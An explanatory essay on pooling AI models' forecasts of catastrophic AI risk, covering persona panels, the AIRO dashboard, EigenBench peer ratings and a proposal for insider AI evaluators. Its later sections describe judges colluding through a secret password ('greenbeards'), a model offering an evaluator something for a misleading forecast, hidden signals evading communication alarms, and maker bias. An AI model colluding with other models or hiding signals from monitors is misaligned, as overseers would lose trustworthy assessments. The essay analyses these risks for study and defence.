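If the correlation ρ between assessors' errors is 0.8, averaging five assessors reduces the variance from v to 0.84v, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 0.80v. The thousand are therefore equivalent to about 1.25 independent assessors. Adding a second group of the same size, whose errors are independent of the first group's, would halve the variance. So the organiser should look for different kinds of model and treat all copies of one model as a single assessor.

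### What Scalable Delphi tested

SaferAI's ransomware study used AI personas alongside human experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested how well such a panel can replace human experts. They gave one language model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and took them through Delphi rounds with an AI mediator.

Nobody can observe the true probability of a hypothetical attack, so the researchers began with questions that have known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI agent's success rate, and asked five personas to predict it from the other agents' results in a single round. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the other agents' average success rate as the prediction gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

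Most of this skill came from knowing which agents were which. When the names of both the agents and the benchmark were removed, the correlation between predictions and results fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two benchmarks. Guessing near the average of the other agents' scores produces a negative correlation automatically, because hiding a high score lowers that average. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, as a newly trained frontier model usually is.

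Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies with human experts. In SaferAI's Cybench pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. In the ransomware study, the AI panels matched the human medians well on probabilities but not on counts, such as the number of attackers. In a study of ice sheets and sea-level rise, both AI panels put the rise by 2050 under strong warming at roughly half the human figure, and their medians for the rise by 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. The panels agreed best near known starting values and worst on distant extrapolations, which is discouraging for forecasts of catastrophe by 2100.

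In the ransomware study, most of the AI personas made the same error on a question about the size of a ransom, given that the victim pays. The briefing listed a 30% chance of payment and an amount of $550,000. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two and started from $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks, including those where nobody pays. Taking the median couldn't correct an error that four out of five shared, and using models from two companies didn't help either. The researchers found the problem by reading the reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again, which brought GPT-5.1 within 6% of the human median. Rerunning the question with nine busy specialists would have been much harder.

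In the same study, different personas on one model gave first-round estimates 2.4 percentage points apart, and the same persona on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, and the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. These figures measure disagreement, not error, but they suggest that changing the model adds more variety than changing the persona. Close agreement among personas in the final round is therefore no sign of accuracy. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the gaps between models.

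### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard that pools AI forecasts of catastrophe. AIRO uses the four eligible models, at most one per family, with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), every week each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' forecasts.

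At launch, AIRO put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Human experts who answered a similar question in May and June gave 0.3%, 2% and 5%. If no such catastrophe happens by 2030, the Brier scores of the two forecasts for that date will differ by only about 0.00001.

Each part of the rule protects against something:

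| Choice | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rank models by an outside capability index | An organiser who picks models for their answers | A capable model can still be a biased forecaster |
| One model per family | Near-copies filling the panel | Two families may share a maker |
| Equal weights | Weights based on irrelevant or noisy records | A poor forecaster counts in full |
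| Median | A single extreme forecast | Two models that err together |

Capability stands in for a track record because no model has a record on catastrophes, and the newest models have hardly any record. A system must wait 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main ranking, so a rule based on that ranking would leave out each new model when its forecasts might be most informative. There is also evidence that forecasting skill rises with general capability. The economist Abaluck repeated an earlier finding that models trained with more computing power forecast better.

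That relationship holds over a wide range of models but is only a rough guide among the best ones. In Metaculus's spring tournament, GPT-5.1 scored higher than the newer GPT-5.2 with the same prompt, although the gap could have been luck. The results for Cassi's system also don't carry over directly to AIRO, which runs general-purpose models that Alexander estimates are about six months behind the specialised systems.

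The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, so the limit of one per family still left only two makers. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6% and a mean of about 5.3%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts averaged 6% and neither was below 4.5%. Anthropic's two models therefore differed by at least three percentage points, which is some reassurance that models from one maker don't simply repeat each other.

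If one model's forecast wrongly fell to zero, the median could drop no lower than the average of the two lowest remaining forecasts. If that model were Opus 5, whose forecast is already the lowest, the median wouldn't change. If both Anthropic models fell to zero, the median would be half of GPT-5.5 Pro's forecast, between 2.3% and 3.8%. Choosing one model from each of four makers would protect against that, but would mean including some less capable models.

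### EigenBench: models that rate one another

AIRO gives its four models equal weight. An organiser could instead have models judge one another's work and compute weights from those judgements. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) does this using EigenTrust. It measures values such as kindness, which, like many safety judgements, have no answer key.

Two models answer the same prompt, usually a question from an internet forum. A third, the judge, reads both answers along with a written list of criteria, comments on each, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge doesn't see which model wrote which answer, and the answering models don't see the criteria. Each judge sees every pair in both orders. If it picks one answer in the first order and the other in the second, the result counts as a tie.

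From thousands of such verdicts, a statistical model estimates a strength sᵢⱼ, how good judge i finds model j's answers, and a number λᵢ for how readily judge i declares ties. Judge i's trust in model j is then

Tᵢⱼ = [sᵢⱼ + ½λᵢ × (sum of √(sᵢⱼsᵢₖ) over all other models k)] / (the same expression added up over all models)

This is the probability that judge i would pick j's answer as the best of all, with two-way ties settled at random. Suppose λ is 1 and a judge gives three models strengths of 4, 1 and 1. The numerator is 4 + ½(2 + 2) = 6 for the first model and 1 + ½(2 + 1) = 2.5 for each of the others. Dividing by the total of 11 gives shares of 55%, 23% and 23%. EigenTrust then combines all the judges' shares into one score for each model.

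Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of eight models on kindness, and Llama 4 Maverick ranked last. Chang and colleagues publish chess-style ratings, which convert back to 16.8% of total trust for Gemini and 8.6% for Llama, compared with 12.5% for an equal share. Weights that close to equal would rarely change a pooled forecast much.

To test whether consensus can track the truth, Chang and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to 448 hard science questions without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking agreed with the models' real accuracy on 93 of 105 pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 200,000 tries. It was less reliable at the top, where the most accurate model came third and the third most accurate came eighth. Trust shares ranged only from 4.8% to 7.6%, while accuracy ranged from 31% to 84%. Beating a random order is also a weak test. Comparing the ranking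 with a plain average of the judges' verdicts would show whether passing trust between models adds anything.

This method suits science questions because models that know the answer agree with one another, while those that don't are wrong in different ways. On the ransom question, however, most personas made the same mistake, so scoring them by peer consensus would have rewarded those that made it. High agreement on a safety claim is therefore weak evidence unless the organiser has reason to think the models' errors differ.

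EigenBench also scores average behaviour. It rests on the premise that models that behave well are good judges of others' behaviour, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably depends on the trait being judged. Kind models may recognise kindness, but it is less clear why a model that rarely fails would be good at spotting rare failures in others.

### Judges with a secret password

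Chang and colleagues also tested collusion by telling some judges to put a secret word, "plebeian", in their own answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. They call these judges greenbeards, after an idea in biology about genes that give their carriers a visible mark and make them help others who have it. They started with three honest personas and added as many as five greenbeards, whose scores climbed quickly. Blind judging didn't prevent this because the secret word was in the answers.

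Chang and colleagues report that the honest personas' scores hardly changed. But they had rescaled those three scores to keep their average fixed, so the result shows only that these personas kept roughly the same standing relative to one another. The greenbeards also didn't always follow their instructions, and the researchers expect more obedient ones would dominate once they were a majority.

EigenBench is exposed to this because it has no pre-trusted set. Suppose the honest judges give the greenbeards a share h of their trust, and the greenbeards give honest models a share g. The greenbeards' total settles at

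h / (h + g)

If h is 40% and g is 10%, they end up with 80% of all trust.

In an appendix, Chang and colleagues describe a version that mixes in verdicts from human judges, who serve as the pre-trusted set. If humans supplied half of the trust in every round, and rated the greenbeards as favorably as the honest models did, the greenbeards' share would fall from 80% to 53%. This would still be a majority, so human judges need either more weight or a way to notice the password.

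### Evaluators inside the labs

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government or independent agency build several AI "evaluators" on top of frontier models and give them read-only access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes, access that outside reviewers lack. Each evaluator would separately forecast the probability of dangerous events over the next one to twelve months if the lab carried on as planned. A high enough forecast would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

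The evaluators would also forecast more frequent "validation events", such as release dates, the benchmark results of unreleased models, and security incidents short of disaster. The results would show whether inside access makes their forecasts better than public ones, and Abaluck wants them compared with human forecasters in this way before any regulator relies on the system. Every question must be as precise as a prediction-market contract. One example is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 contributing substantially, if OpenAI releases a model of that name without certain safeguards.

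In an analysis of ForecastBench that supports the proposal, Abaluck uses only earlier rounds to predict which model will do best, then scores that model on the current round, to avoid crediting lucky winners. By this measure, the best models of 2025–26 were still significantly better than those of 2024 (p = 0.013). The proposal doesn't require evaluators to be chosen this way, but the method would be sound and easy for an agency to adopt.

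Abaluck worries that a capable model might offer an evaluator something in return for a misleading forecast. To prevent this, the agency uses evaluators of different origins, keeps their identities secret from the labs, and sets alarms for any communication between an evaluator and a model it assesses, which brings harsh regulatory consequences. The evaluators run in a sealed environment to protect trade secrets, and release only their probabilities and an explanation that regulators can read.

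The weak point is the need for evaluators with different origins. Evaluators built on frontier models come from the companies under regulation or from their competitors, and AIRO's first four models came from only two makers. Having so few candidates also makes it harder for the agency to keep secret which models it uses. A secret password like the greenbeards' could also appear in a lab's ordinary code or notes, where an alarm for direct communication might miss it.

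The evaluators would also have to answer conditional questions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute is preparing a new benchmark. It is also using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real decision such as a regulator pausing a lab.

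### A new version has no record

Companies replace their models every few months, so an organiser often has a long record for a model that nobody uses any more. A record may also reflect the model's settings and prompt. In the spring bot tournament, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points when set to reason at length and 4.6 otherwise. In an EigenBench test of five models with five personas each, the persona explained 79% of the variation in scores and the model 21%. The organiser should therefore attach each record to an exact combination of model version, prompt, settings and search tools, and treat the model as a new assessor when any of these changes.

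Testing a new model on old questions can't safely replace a track record, because the model may have learned the outcomes during training. The test would then measure memory rather than forecasting skill.

The simplest remedy is to let the new version forecast alongside the old one for a few weeks, without any weight, while short-term questions resolve. Until then it can borrow part of its predecessor's record. Suppose the old version had a mean Brier score of 0.15, and the organiser counts that as if it came from 20 questions answered by the new one. If the new version then averages 0.10 over 40 questions, its working score is

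(20 × 0.15 + 40 × 0.10) / 60 = 0.117

This also stops a company from escaping a bad record by renaming its model, but the company can still enter many versions at once and promote whichever scores best by chance. On ForecastBench's provisional ranking, one company held the top three places with three submissions. Skill may well explain that result, but an organiser should require each maker to name its official entry before the questions resolve.

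A developer could also let a model earn a good record and then quietly change the model under the same name. The organiser could prevent this by running a fixed copy on its own computers, though companies may refuse to provide one. Otherwise, the organiser can periodically repeat old prompts and look for unexplained changes in the answers.

### When a model judges its own maker

The AI model on the cyberattack panel may come from the company whose release is under review. This could affect the model's assessment even if it has nothing like loyalty, because the company chose its training data, which may include the company's own account of how safe its products are.

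Models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable. When Chang and colleagues asked eight models to rate their own kindness from 1 to 7, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score but the other models ranked it sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest score and was ranked third. They found less evidence that models favour related models. Adding Claude 3.5 Haiku to the group raised Claude 4 Sonnet's rating by 13 points and adding Sonnet lowered Haiku's by 7, both small changes. But the judges didn't know whose answers they were reading, so this finding may not apply to safety reports, which normally carry the company's name.

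Barring models from judging their makers is easy, but when there are few makers, it leaves the assessment to competitors. On AIRO's first panel, excluding Anthropic's models from a question about Anthropic would leave only two models, both from OpenAI. Suppose each company's model puts the risk of its own maker's release at 3% and the rival's at 6%. Both releases get the same pair of scores, so a difference in their safety can't explain the gap, which must come from the judges. But the scores don't show whether the models underestimate the risk of their own makers' releases or overestimate the risk of their rivals'.

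The organiser can test an AI model for bias towards its maker in a way that wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the earlier readings. The organiser gives the model the same safety report 100 times with its maker's name on it and 100 times with a rival's, starting afresh each time. If its estimates average 4% with its maker's name and 7% with the rival's, the name alone changes the estimate by three percentage points, and the organiser can correct for that without waiting for any outcome.

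The test works only if the model treats the name on the report as real. Technical details in the report may identify the company anyway, and a maker that expects the test can train its model to pass. Because the test measures only the effect of the name, it would also miss a model that overrates arguments in its maker's style, whoever is named as the author. For these reasons, the cap on each employer's total weight should also cover all the models, versions and personas that the employer makes.
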